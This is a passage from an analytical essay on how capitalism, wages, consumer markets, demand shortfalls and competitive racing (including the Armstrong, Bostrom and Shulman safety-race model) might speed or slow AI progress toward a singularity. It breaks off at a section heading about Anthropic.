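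The economic historian Robert Allen used this kind of comparison to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. He argued that British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so labour-saving machines were profitable there first. For the spinning jenny, a hand-driven machine that spun many threads at once, he estimated a yearly return of 38% in Britain, 2.5% in France and a loss in India. If he is right, cheap labour discourages people from inventing machines as well as buying them, because few will spend years perfecting a machine that nobody nearby would buy. Other historians dispute his wage figures. In 2019 Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider reported that British hand spinners, mostly women and children, had earned very little. If so, high wages could not have been the motive for the spinning jenny, Allen's best-known example.

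Scaruffi (2018) argues in *Intelligence is not Artificial* that computing has followed the same rule. He thinks companies automated work because labour became expensive, and that much of the technology had been feasible for decades before anyone found it worth buying. He also wrote that no software could yet write other software. Software gained that ability within a few years, much faster than wages have risen, so the price of labour can't be the whole explanation.

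The argument works best for robots. A machine that sews shirts competes with some of the worst-paid people in the world, but AI research is done by some of the best-paid, so Marx's condition favours the kind of automation that a singularity needs most. Low wages also protect a job only while the machine's price stays high. If the cost of running the $20,000 system halved every year, it would undercut even the worker on $8,000 within two years.

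Cheap labour has even helped AI advance. Modern image recognition grew out of ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs that tens of thousands of people sorted by subject online for very small payments. The collection would have been far too expensive to build at research laboratory wages.

### Control and paperwork

The anthropologist David Graeber (2012), in *Of flying cars and the declining rate of profit*, asked what had happened to the robot factories and Moon bases that people in the 1960s expected. Part of his answer was cheap labour. Container ships and better communications let companies move production to poorer countries, where workers made high-tech trainers on the equivalent of old-fashioned sewing machines.

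Marx expected competition to force factory owners to mechanise, even though he believed that profit comes only from human labour and that machines would therefore lower the general rate of profit. Economists have argued about this theory of profit for 150 years. Graeber writes that if it is true, moving the factories instead of automating them made good sense.

Graeber also argues that once the Soviet Union no longer seemed a serious rival in space, American planners turned research towards weapons, surveillance and the management of workers. According to Graeber, about 95% of robotics research funding went through the Pentagon, which cared more about drones than about automating paper mills. Universities meanwhile adopted corporate management methods, so scientists spent their time competing for grants. Applicants have to persuade the judges in advance that an idea will work, which nobody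 can do for a truly original one. Graeber contrasts the "poetic technologies" of earlier times, which served wild ambitions such as reaching the Moon, with the "bureaucratic technologies" of his own time.

He complained that we still had no computers that could hold an interesting conversation. Ten years later, a private company in the same economic system built ChatGPT. This counts against the idea that this kind of capitalism can't produce ambitious technology at all, though it doesn't rule out a long delay beforehand. Some of his evidence for stagnation is also doubtful. He writes that growth in the number of scientific papers began levelling off around 1970, but later counts show that the growth continued.

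His point about grants is more convincing. Neural networks, the basis of modern AI, were out of fashion for years, and few funders were interested in them. From 2004 a Canadian research institute, CIFAR, supported a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton that kept working on them. If more institutions had paid for unfashionable ideas, the breakthroughs of the following decade might have come sooner.

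But the paperwork that Graeber disliked has created a good market for AI. Graeber wrote that no population in history had spent so much time filling in forms, and a society like that will pay well for a machine that reads and writes documents. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Demand for automating paperwork now helps fund some ambitious research, although bureaucracy may have held back such research for decades.

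### Lost in entertainment

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006) made the most sweeping version of the argument in *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*. He argued that we have met no aliens because they become addicted to computer games. The paradox, raised by the physicist Enrico Fermi, is that we have met none even though the galaxy holds about 100 billion stars and an intelligent species could colonise it within a few million years.

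Miller starts from the desires that evolution gave us as imperfect proxies for fitness, such as our liking for tasty food. He argues that technology gets better at satisfying these desires than at supplying what they once led to, because the imitation, which he calls "fake fitness", is easier to produce. Watching a sitcom such as *Friends* takes less effort than maintaining friendships, and filming a story about colonising the galaxy is much easier than doing it. A species that keeps choosing the imitation has fewer children and loses interest in difficult projects, presumably including building a superintelligence.

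This is hard to test. We know of only one technological species, and its history isn't over. We would also hear nothing from aliens if life were rare, if civilisations destroyed themselves or if we were listening in the wrong way. Miller expects some families to resist temptation through self-control and eventually inherit the Earth, so both a decline and a recovery would fit his theory. This expectation also weakens his answer to the Fermi paradox. If disciplined survivors usually take over, some should have reached other stars by now, and one such species might be enough to fill the galaxy.

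AI research could continue even if nearly everyone succumbed to games. A few thousand people who would rather build AI than play may be enough, especially if spending on games funds their work.

Part of the conjecture can be tested on Earth, because Miller also says that entertainment is already drawing inventors away from harder work. He complains that MIT graduates apply to design games for Electronic Arts instead of rockets for NASA. He also notes that the companies with the most patents in 2005 included IBM, Intel, Micron and Samsung but not Boeing, and takes this as a sign that invention had turned to virtual entertainment. But those companies make processors and memory, which AI needs as much as games do. Game designers can also move into AI research. Demis Hassabis designed video games before he co-founded DeepMind, and some of DeepMind's first successes were programs that learned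 to play Atari games.

### The chips that games paid for

Video games contributed more to AI through their hardware. To draw a moving scene, a computer must calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second. These calculations are simple and mostly independent of one another, so graphics chips do thousands at once. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that can run in parallel, although the designers of the first graphics chips didn't have this use in mind.

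In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network called AlexNet on ImageNet's photographs in five or six days, using two graphics cards made for gamers. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The result led much of the field to switch to neural networks.

Gamers had by then been paying for faster graphics chips for well over a decade. Even in the financial year that ended in January 2016, Nvidia, the leading maker, earned about $2.8 billion from games and only $340 million from data centres. Without gamers, somebody else would have had to spend billions of dollars developing a chip for an AI technique that hardly anyone believed in.

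This seriously weakens the claim that consumer spending on amusement holds back progress. But the benefit to AI was partly luck, and it also depended on Nvidia spending heavily from 2006 to make its chips programmable for other purposes, long before AI brought in much money. The next popular entertainment may not need technology that AI research can use. AI-generated video may be more likely than most to help, because making it requires large models and the same chips, but a cleverer way of placing advertisements might contribute very little.

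### Where the computing power goes

If consumer markets were crowding out research, AI companies would devote most of their chips to serving customers. The available figures come from different methods, so they aren't strictly comparable.

| Company and period | Research, training and internal use | Serving customers, including free users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | About 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
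| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |

OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose in 2025, even as its share of the company's computing budget fell. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the research share fell to half in 2025. Epoch puts OpenAI's planned computing budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple that of 2025, which implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. Half of that is a little over $8 billion, about two thirds more than research received in 2024.

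At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of the computing bill that went to serving customers shrank over the year, even though revenue grew fourteenfold. The table's percentages are calculated from dollar figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which are partly the outlet's own estimates. Anthropic also told investors that customers had consistently wanted more computing power than it had. It could presumably have sold more by moving chips from research, but it chose not to. However, some of the 66% covers its own staff using Claude, and the company doesn't disclose how much.

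#### What the 90% figure leaves out

About $500 million of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went on final training runs for the models it released. Cunningham and colleagues cite the other 90% as an estimate when they discuss computing power for experiments. That share was about two thirds of OpenAI's total spending on computing that year, including the computing used to serve customers, so at first sight OpenAI seems to have put research ahead of sales.

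That reading goes too far, because the 90% is everything left after the final runs. It includes small trials of new ideas, but also producing artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released. A test of a new learning method and a test of a friendlier tone for ChatGPT both count. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much went to basic research and how much to upcoming products, which a critic of consumer capitalism would want to know.

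It also measures spending rather than calculations. Denain and Wu explain that chips stand idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix faults or wait between runs, so experiments probably took a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are estimates. Epoch AI also doesn't know how OpenAI separates training from research, and assumed that the company spread its research costs over two years. If OpenAI spread them over three, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs would take 8%, so the broad conclusion doesn't depend much on that assumption. The figures exclude the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

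Two smaller companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up 12.3% of spending on research computing at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax.

MiniMax also provides some evidence that sales affect what a company trains. Denain and Wu estimate that it spent about $18 million on the final training of Hailuo 02, a video generator, or roughly 40% of the cost of all its final training runs in 2025. Hailuo brought in about a third of the company's revenue. But the estimate ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and they justify it partly by Hailuo's importance for sales, so it can't prove that sales and training spending are linked. OpenAI's spending on video is even less certain. On Epoch's ranges, the version of Sora that OpenAI released in 2024 could have taken anywhere from a fiftieth to ten times as much computation as GPT-4o.

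### One model, many customers

Consumers want many different things, which gives companies a reason to make AI more general. Suppose there are 100 kinds of customer, and each kind would pay $30 million in total for an AI system that suited its needs. If a specialised model for one kind of customer costs $50 million to train, nobody will build one. A general model that costs $1 billion and serves all 100 kinds would bring in $3 billion.

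A general model can beat specialised ones even if it is slightly worse at each job, as long as customers find it good enough. Szabo expects specialised programs to beat general ones, but he doesn't account for the saving from using one model for many jobs. That saving is smaller where one design can't do two jobs well, which may be why MiniMax trains a separate model for video. A model that serves many markets will be good at the kinds of work that many people already pay for, but not necessarily at science.

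The market for programming help may be the best reply to the idea that consumer markets steer AI research away from general intelligence. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms. A company whose customers wanted only companionship would have to develop those abilities at its own expense, while a company that sells programming help is paid to develop one of them. Its customers pay for computing power and report failures, and its own researchers can use every improvement the next day.

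Most customers pay to have a task done that they have already chosen, and very few will pay for good judgement about which AI research experiment to run next. Markets therefore reward the engineering at which AI agents already excel much more than the research decisions at which they still did badly in the summer of 2026. The main buyers of that judgement are the AI laboratories, which have a strong motive to pay for it, at least if Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's business plan depends on AI systems that can build their successors.

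## Would automation run out of customers before a singularity?

AI companies can sell to consumers, or to firms that serve consumers, only while those consumers have money. Most people get their money from a job, either their own or a relative's. If AI took over enough jobs, the firms that had paid for it might have too few customers who could afford their products. Investors might then stop funding better AI, and progress would stall.

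### Ford's paradox

Martin Ford (2009), in *The Lights in the Tunnel*, called this the technology paradox. He had founded a software company in Silicon Valley, and he wrote the book during the recession that followed the financial crisis of 2008. In slightly different words, his argument runs:

1. Most people do routine work that doesn't require the full range of human intelligence. Machines with narrow skills could take over much of it, as autopilots already fly and land airliners.
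2. Such machines are much easier to build than a superintelligence, so they will come first.
3. People who lose their jobs to them will spend less, and people who fear losing their jobs will save more.
4. Building the most advanced technology will take trillions of dollars, and investors will pay only if they expect customers for the results.
5. Without those customers, technology could slow dramatically or stop before it reaches superintelligence.

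Ford thought the slump could begin well before most jobs had gone, because share and house prices depend on people expecting consumers to keep spending. He thought it was avoidable, and wanted governments to tax businesses and pay an income to people whose work had disappeared, with larger payments for those who studied. He accepted that superintelligent machines might find another way to decide what to produce, but pointed out that this would be a planned economy, like the Soviet Union's.

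The second step now looks doubtful. AI is much better at programming than at physical work, so highly paid technical jobs may be automated before many of the routine ones Ford had in mind. A laboratory might automate its own research while most drivers, nurses and shop workers still had wages to spend.

### Ghost GDP

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published a similar argument as fiction. *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", is written as a memo from June 2028. By then, companies have replaced many of their office workers with AI agents. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now drives for Uber and earns $45,000. People like her cut their spending, software companies default on their loans, and lenders begin to worry about mortgages that had seemed completely safe. Unemployment is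 10.2%, and American share prices are 38% below their October 2026 peak.

Commentators in the story coin the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy", because the machines that produce it don't buy anything. (GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces.)

Much of this appeared seventeen years earlier in a blog post, *Why I think Robin Hanson is wrong* (Ford, 2009). Ford imagined unemployment passing 15% and then 20%, while homeowners decided to hoard cash and stop paying their mortgages.

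The two accounts differ on what happens to AI. In Citrini's story, the cycle of layoffs has "no natural brake", because companies pay for AI with the wages they save. One company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its combined spending falls by 14%, but its spending on AI quadruples. If most companies did this, AI would grow faster during a slump in consumer spending, which is the opposite of Ford's conclusion.

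But savings on wages can pay for this only up to a point. If the company dismissed everyone and spent its entire original $105 million budget on AI, it would be spending about five times the $20 million. After that, its AI spending could grow only with its revenue, which is falling in the story. Citrini's cycle would therefore delay Ford's brake, not remove it.

The essay appeared on a Sunday and share prices fell the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this was the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. IBM's shares fell by about 13% that Monday, according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026). But investors had other worries that week, and Brady (2026) reported in *Fortune* that European shares fell as new American tariffs took effect. Even if the essay did cause a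 fall, that would show only that it frightened investors, or that they expected it to frighten others.

### Ten firms and ten workers

Why would companies destroy their own market if they could see it happening? Suppose ten firms each employ one worker for 100 a year, and each worker spends all of it equally across the ten firms. An AI system can do each job for 60.

A firm that automates alone saves 40. Its former worker stops spending 100, but only 10 of that went to this firm, so the firm gains 30 overall and each of the other nine loses 10 in sales. If all ten firms automate, each saves 40 but loses 100 in sales, which leaves it 60 worse off.

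Foresight doesn't help, because no firm can protect itself by holding back:

| Other firms that automate | Change in profit if this firm keeps its worker | Change in profit if it automates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +30 |
| Five | −50 | −20 |
| All nine | −90 | −60 |

Automating leaves the firm 30 better off in every row, whatever the other firms do. Its layoff also reduces the other firms' sales, an effect called a demand externality.

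The example assumes that laid-off workers have no new job, savings or benefits to live on. It also assumes that firms' profits fall by as much as their sales revenue, as they would if the firms kept making the same goods but had to sell them for less. And it assumes, for now, that nobody else spends the money the workers used to earn.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, worked out the general rule. If fitting AI into the business costs nothing, a firm acting alone automates a job when

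s > ℓ/N

whereas firms that agreed to maximise their joint profit would do so only when

s > ℓ

Here s is the saving on each job, N is the number of firms, and ℓ is the spending that the industry loses for each job automated:

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

The wage is w, the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products is λ, and the share of the lost income that new jobs or benefits replace is η. In the example, λ is 1 and η is 0, so ℓ is 100. The saving of 40 is more than a tenth of ℓ but less than all of it. With only two firms, each would lose 50 from its own layoff, so neither would automate. More competition therefore makes the problem worse, and so does cheaper AI, because it gives firms a reason to automate even in markets with fewer firms.

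Their full model includes the cost of integrating AI, which rises with each additional task automated. In one illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of the income they lose to automation. For a wage of 100, automation therefore saves 70 and reduces spending on those products by 35. With many competing firms, the industry would then automate twice as many tasks as would be best for the firms as a group. Cooperating firms would still automate a lot, because in this case AI saves them more than they lose in sales.

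The externality leads companies to buy more AI, and to buy it sooner, than they would if each bore the full loss of sales that its automation caused. AI companies receive that money first, and any slowdown comes later, when the buyers' sales fall. If the slump came two years after the buying began, and AI capability doubled every four months until then, capability would already be 64 times as high.

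### Where the money goes

When all ten firms in the example automate, they lose 600 between them. That is exactly what they paid for AI, so the money is now with the AI suppliers. What happens next depends on who spends it. In this table, every purchase is from the ten firms:

| What happens to the money | The ten firms' sales | Their costs | Their profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation, workers spend their wages | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
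| After automation, nobody spends anything | 0 | 600 | −600 |
| AI suppliers spend the 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| AI suppliers spend the 600, and the firms' owners spend or invest 400 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

In the last row, total demand is the same as before. The owners' spending creates the sales that give them their profit of 400. Demand falls only if the people who receive the 600 and the 400 neither spend nor invest it. Money they put in a bank can still be spent, because the bank can lend it to somebody who wants to build something. In a slump, though, businesses may not want to borrow, and then the savings sit idle.

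AI suppliers and shareholders wouldn't buy the same things as the workers. They might buy chips, power stations and expensive houses, so a supermarket chain could fail while a chip maker grew. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a single industry, and in their basic version its owners buy none of its products. They report that firms still automate too much when owners spend some of their profits on those products. Their model explains how an industry can damage itself, but it doesn't show that the whole economy would run out of demand.

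The trading firm Citadel Securities used a similar argument against Citrini. A country's output equals the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If output rises, at least one of these must rise too, so output can't surge while total spending collapses. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Citadel added that Citrini's scenario could happen only if wages collapsed and the owners of capital spent none of their gains, which has never happened.

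This is a good objection to the phrase "Ghost GDP" but a weaker one to Citrini Research's story, in which real GDP eventually shrinks in early 2027. The accounts balance in every recession, because output and spending fall together. They also balance when goods pile up in warehouses, because statisticians count unsold stock as investment. Accounting therefore can't show whether the people who gain from AI would spend enough to keep GDP from shrinking, since that depends on how they behave.

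Falling prices would help. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht complains that Citrini never asks what happens to the price of the work that AI takes over. In the example, competition could push prices down by as much as 40%, and anyone who still had an income could buy the same goods with money left over. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), Tyler Cowen answers "No" because he expects rapid progress to produce new goods that people would badly want to buy.

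Lower prices help people much less when they have no income. Ford wrote in 2009 that many low-paid workers would struggle to pay for housing and healthcare even if everything at Walmart were free. The new goods Cowen describes can sustain total spending, but the people who buy them may not be the people who lost their jobs.

Citadel also argues that layoffs would slow down before they could destroy demand. Replacing many office workers would take far more computing power than companies now use for this, which would raise the price of computing until some human workers were cheaper. In the example, a firm would stop automating once AI cost more than 90, because it would save less than the 10 it lost in sales. But a high price encourages companies to build more chip factories, so this limit would weaken as supply caught up.

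### Growth with few customers

Robin Hanson thought that Ford had misunderstood markets. He argued on Overcoming Bias that when workers' share of income falls, capital owners' share has to rise, and companies can then make what the rich want and innovate for them just as well. In a later post there, he wrote that an economy can do fine even if median demand falls, as long as average demand grows.

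Suppose nine households have 60 each to spend and a tenth has 460, for a total of 1,000. Automation then cuts the nine households' budgets to 20 each and raises the tenth's to 1,820. Total spending doubles to 2,000, even though the typical household has two thirds less to spend.

Ford objected that nobody can sell 40 mobile phones to one person, however rich. That is true of phones, but a billionaire can pay for a data centre or a search for a cure for ageing. Hanson accepted that such inequality might be morally wrong and politically dangerous, but denied that it would make the economy collapse.

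Ford's better reply was about speed. He asked how the financial system would survive if machines went from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years, a pace Hanson had considered possible. Hanson answered that a sudden change would be disruptive but need not reduce production. Ford pointed to the recession then under way, in which production had fallen. People can cut their spending within weeks, but industries that serve the rich take years to grow. Such a collapse would probably be temporary, but it could still interrupt AI funding.

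#### Machines that make machines

An economy could need even fewer consumers if machines mostly produced more machines. Ford rejected this idea in an online discussion, arguing that only people are final consumers. When General Motors buys steel, he wrote, the steel counts towards GDP only once somebody buys the car.

He was right about steel, which becomes part of the car. But a robot or an AI chip that a company buys to use for several years counts as investment straight away, whoever the company's customers are. Ford's deeper reason was that companies invest because they expect to sell something to consumers later. That is usually true, but a government may want AI for its army, and some investors may want a superintelligence for what it could do for them personally.

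Suppose a group of owners has machines worth 1,000, which produce 300 a year after subtracting wear and tear. The owners consume 50 and turn the other 250 into new machines. If the rate of return and the share reinvested stay the same, the stock of machines grows by 25% a year and is more than nine times as large after ten years, without anyone outside the group buying anything.

Nobody has built an economy like this, and today's chip factories depend on people at every stage, from mining to maintenance. The example counters the claim that a singularity requires mass consumption, but it gives little reassurance about a slump that comes before machines can do all that work.

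#### Engels' pause

In Britain during the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, factories kept mechanising and output per person rose while wages stagnated. Economists call this Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who noticed it. The episode is only a partial test of whether technology can advance while ordinary workers fall behind, because British factories could sell abroad, and Ford's argument is about the whole world, which has no export markets.

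Robert Allen, who named the pause, told the *Financial Times* that the United States and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s, as Lichtenberg reports. Citrini Research estimates that labour's share of American output fell from 64% in 1974 to 56% in 2024. Computing improved enormously during those fifty years, so a slow shift of income away from workers doesn't stop technology from advancing. In Citrini's scenario, the share drops another ten percentage points in four years, and we can't learn much from either pause about a change that fast.

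### Replacing the lost wages

A government can also give people money to spend, by borrowing or by taxing those who have gained from automation. The blogger Noah Smith thinks AI probably won't crash the economy and that "we know how to deal with it" if it does (*The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, Noahpinion).

This kind of slump should be easier to treat than most in one respect, because the machines can still produce as much as before. Extra spending should therefore bring idle capacity back into use before it raises prices much. Redistribution also gets easier as AI gets cheaper. In the example, a firm that replaces a wage of 100 with AI costing 60 saves 40, which is too little to make up for the lost wage. If the AI cost 10, the firm would save 90.

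The American government relies heavily on taxing wages, so it would collect less revenue just as more people needed help. Citrini imagines two laws to deal with this. One would pay displaced workers using borrowed money and a tax on AI use, and the other would give the public a share of AI's profits.

A universal basic income and a tax on automation would have very different effects on a singularity. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a basic income, a regular payment to everybody, would not stop firms from automating too much, and that only a tax on automation would. In the example, each firm would still save 40 and lose only 10 under a basic income. A tax of 90 per job would make each firm pay for the sales that its layoff costs the others, so none would automate. A basic income would therefore keep customers in the market while automation continued, whereas an automation tax would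 shrink the market for AI.

Governments may be too slow to do either. Ford noted that American healthcare reform failed after 1993 and that Congress was still working on it sixteen years later. By then, the internet had gone from obscurity to everyday use. He also expected workers in almost every occupation to demand restrictions on technology, which he called a "war on technology". People who lose their jobs can still vote even when they have much less to spend, so mass unemployment might slow AI through politics before falling sales do.

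### The job figures so far

The American unemployment rate was 4.2% in September 2026. To reach the 10.2% in Citrini's scenario by June 2028, it would have to rise by six percentage points in 21 months. That is somewhat faster than during the financial crisis, when it rose by five points in the 22 months from December 2007 to October 2009. Such a rise is possible, but it hadn't started by September 2026.

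The unemployment rate could miss the early stages, though. Citrini's former product manager counts as employed when she drives for Uber, although she earns a quarter of her old salary. The rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

Young workers are the clearest sign of trouble. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall. AI may not be the only cause of the gap. Lichtenberg mentions the possibility that hiring has also been weak in recent years because companies took on too many people after the pandemic.

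Even if AI caused the whole gap, it would be unlikely to produce Ford's slump soon, because people in their early twenties earn and spend relatively little. Citrini Research says the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, so its scenario depends on layoffs among experienced, well-paid staff.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite some layoffs that have already happened. The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025. Employers cited AI as a main reason in over half of those cases, though some may have blamed AI because shareholders would take that better than an admission of overhiring. The United States has about 160 million workers, so even if all these layoffs were American, they affected fewer than one worker in a thousand. Job advertisements for software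 engineers were up 11% in early 2026 from a year before, according to figures from the jobs website Indeed that Citadel used in its reply.

Ford expected machines to be able to do most routine jobs by about 2029, which is still a few years away. But AI research was already speeding up in 2026, when few consumers had lost their wages to automation. If research can be automated within a few years, as several laboratories hope, that could happen before a shortage of customers develops.

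A financial crash could come sooner, because share prices can fall long before jobs disappear. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, considers spending on AI fragile and thinks high share prices have supported American demand more than building data centres has. If investors lost faith in AI and share prices fell, households that felt poorer would spend less, and AI laboratories would find it harder to raise money.

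The delay might still be short. If a crash halved purchases of new AI chips for one year, the world's stock would grow 2.15-fold that year instead of the recent 3.3-fold. Once purchases recovered enough to restore the earlier growth rate, the stock would be about four months behind its earlier path. A crash that stopped all purchases for three years would delay it by three years. A shortage of customers would hold AI back much longer than that only if governments left demand depressed and the owners of the machines found nothing else worth building.

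## Does competition for profit speed AI up?

Capitalism drives companies that don't innovate out of business, though it may also steer research towards whatever sells and may one day run short of customers. Karl Marx, who hoped capitalism would fall, and the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who feared it would, both thought the pressure to innovate forced its technology to keep changing. If they were right, competition for profit could bring a singularity closer.

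### Innovate or go under

In *The Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Friedrich Engels wrote that the owners of industry "cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production". Marx later explained why in *Capital*, with an example that runs roughly as follows:

1. An article normally sells for a shilling, or 12 pence.
2. One manufacturer finds a method that doubles what his workers make in a day. He could now sell the article for 9 pence at the usual profit.
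3. He charges 10 pence, which undercuts everyone else and earns him an extra penny on each one.
4. His rivals have to copy him. Once they have, the price falls to 9 pence and the extra penny disappears.
5. To earn it again, somebody has to find another improvement.

Nobody in this example has to care about progress. A manufacturer who keeps the old method simply goes out of business.

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), Schumpeter argued that cheaper versions of the same product threaten a firm much less than new products and methods, which can destroy it. He called this process creative destruction. But he also thought companies would risk money on something new only if they expected a temporary monopoly, so he didn't believe more competition always meant more innovation.

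Later evidence supports him. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues compared British companies' patents with the strength of competition in their industries. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argued that a firm level with its rivals can get ahead of them by innovating, while a firm far behind sees little profit in catching up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another within months, so they seem to be in the position where competition encourages innovation most, although patents in older industries are only a rough guide to AI.

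### Land's runaway machine

The British philosopher Nick Land regards capitalism and AI as two sides of one process. In *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* ("teleological identity" means that both are heading for the same end), Land (2014) told a conference that this idea had guided all his work for twenty years. His main evidence is that economists describe markets as organising themselves with nobody in charge, much as some engineers build intelligent behaviour out of simple parts with no central plan. One of his inspirations was *Out of Control* by Kevin Kelly, who later criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion.

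In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land argues that under capitalism, commerce and industry amplify each other's growth, unlike a thermostat, which corrects every change in temperature. He describes humanity as capitalism's "temporary host, not its master". He expects attempts to stop the process to come too late, because the time for decisions shrinks as everything speeds up. A critic in e-flux summarises this as a belief that the speed of capitalism alone could produce a singularity.

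Land asserts this much more than he argues for it, and the likeness between capitalism and AI is not evidence for it. Scott Alexander discusses that likeness in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a reply to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang had suggested that people who fear superintelligence are really picturing capitalism. Alexander accepts that companies and future AI systems may both pursue a goal relentlessly, but he denies that this is evidence about what AI will do.

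Land's claim also can't be tested as he states it, because he counts anything that can sustain the acceleration as capital by definition. If a government laboratory started a singularity, he could call the laboratory capitalist. His feedback loop is more useful than his definition, since economists can try to measure how much new technology each extra sale pays for.

### A curve that began in 1750

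In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) uses the link between capitalism and growth to argue against the singularity. Believers in the singularity often cite a chart of human productivity from prehistory to the present, which rises very slowly until about 1750 and then shoots up. Nordmann doesn't find this surprising, because an economic system that depends on growth began to spread at about that time. He adds that new markets and a finer division of labour can raise output without any advance in technology.

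He even doubts that technology has accelerated. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics arrive, and child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80% in those years. He thinks the inventions of his own lifetime have made much less difference. Readers answered with long lists of recent inventions, so the comparison depends heavily on what one counts.

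Nordmann's point about the chart is stronger. If capitalism caused the steep part, extending the line into the future assumes that capitalism, or something equally good at producing growth, will continue. The same is true of narrower trends. Nordmann notes that the regular doubling of chip density lasted partly because chip makers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it. They would have had little reason to do so without customers.

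The dates alone don't prove that capitalism was the cause, since modern science and steam power spread in the same period. A trend can also continue under a different system from the one that began it. The Soviet Union industrialised quickly with methods that capitalist countries had developed, although its growth slowed badly after about 1970. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't rely on the chart. If AI research became self-sustaining, it would still need chips and electricity, but a government could supply those. Capitalism would have to last only until the research no longer needed private investment.

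### Why a race makes teams careless

Competition can also speed AI up by making developers skip precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each of n teams has a random level of skill between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
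3. The team with the highest score, which is its skill minus its caution, builds the AI.
4. If the winner's caution is s, its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e is enmity, and when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, µ is 2, e is 1, and nobody knows how skilled anyone is. Winning is worth s, the team's level of caution. If one team lowers its caution by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point, so it gains 0.005 × s. But its AI is also slightly more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Since it already had a one-in-five chance of winning, this reduces its expected payoff by 0.01 × 1/5, or 0.002. The gain and the loss are equal when s is 0.4, so a team more cautious than that would benefit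 from lowering its caution.

With only two teams, each has an even chance of winning, so the same cut costs 0.005 and neither team gains by taking any risk. The general rule is

caution = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Teams are less cautious when there are more of them, because each is less likely to be the one whose AI causes a disaster. They are also less cautious when they are more hostile to each other.

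Knowledge makes things worse. This table gives the chance of a disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When every team's skill is public, the leader knows exactly how far ahead it is and can be only as cautious as that lead allows. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

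Adding teams can reduce the danger in one case, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also assume a single winner and treat precautions only as a handicap, whereas a real company may lose customers or face lawsuits if its AI does harm. The model doesn't require the teams to want profit, so two governments that feared each other enough would behave the same way.

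### Anthropic's dropped pledge

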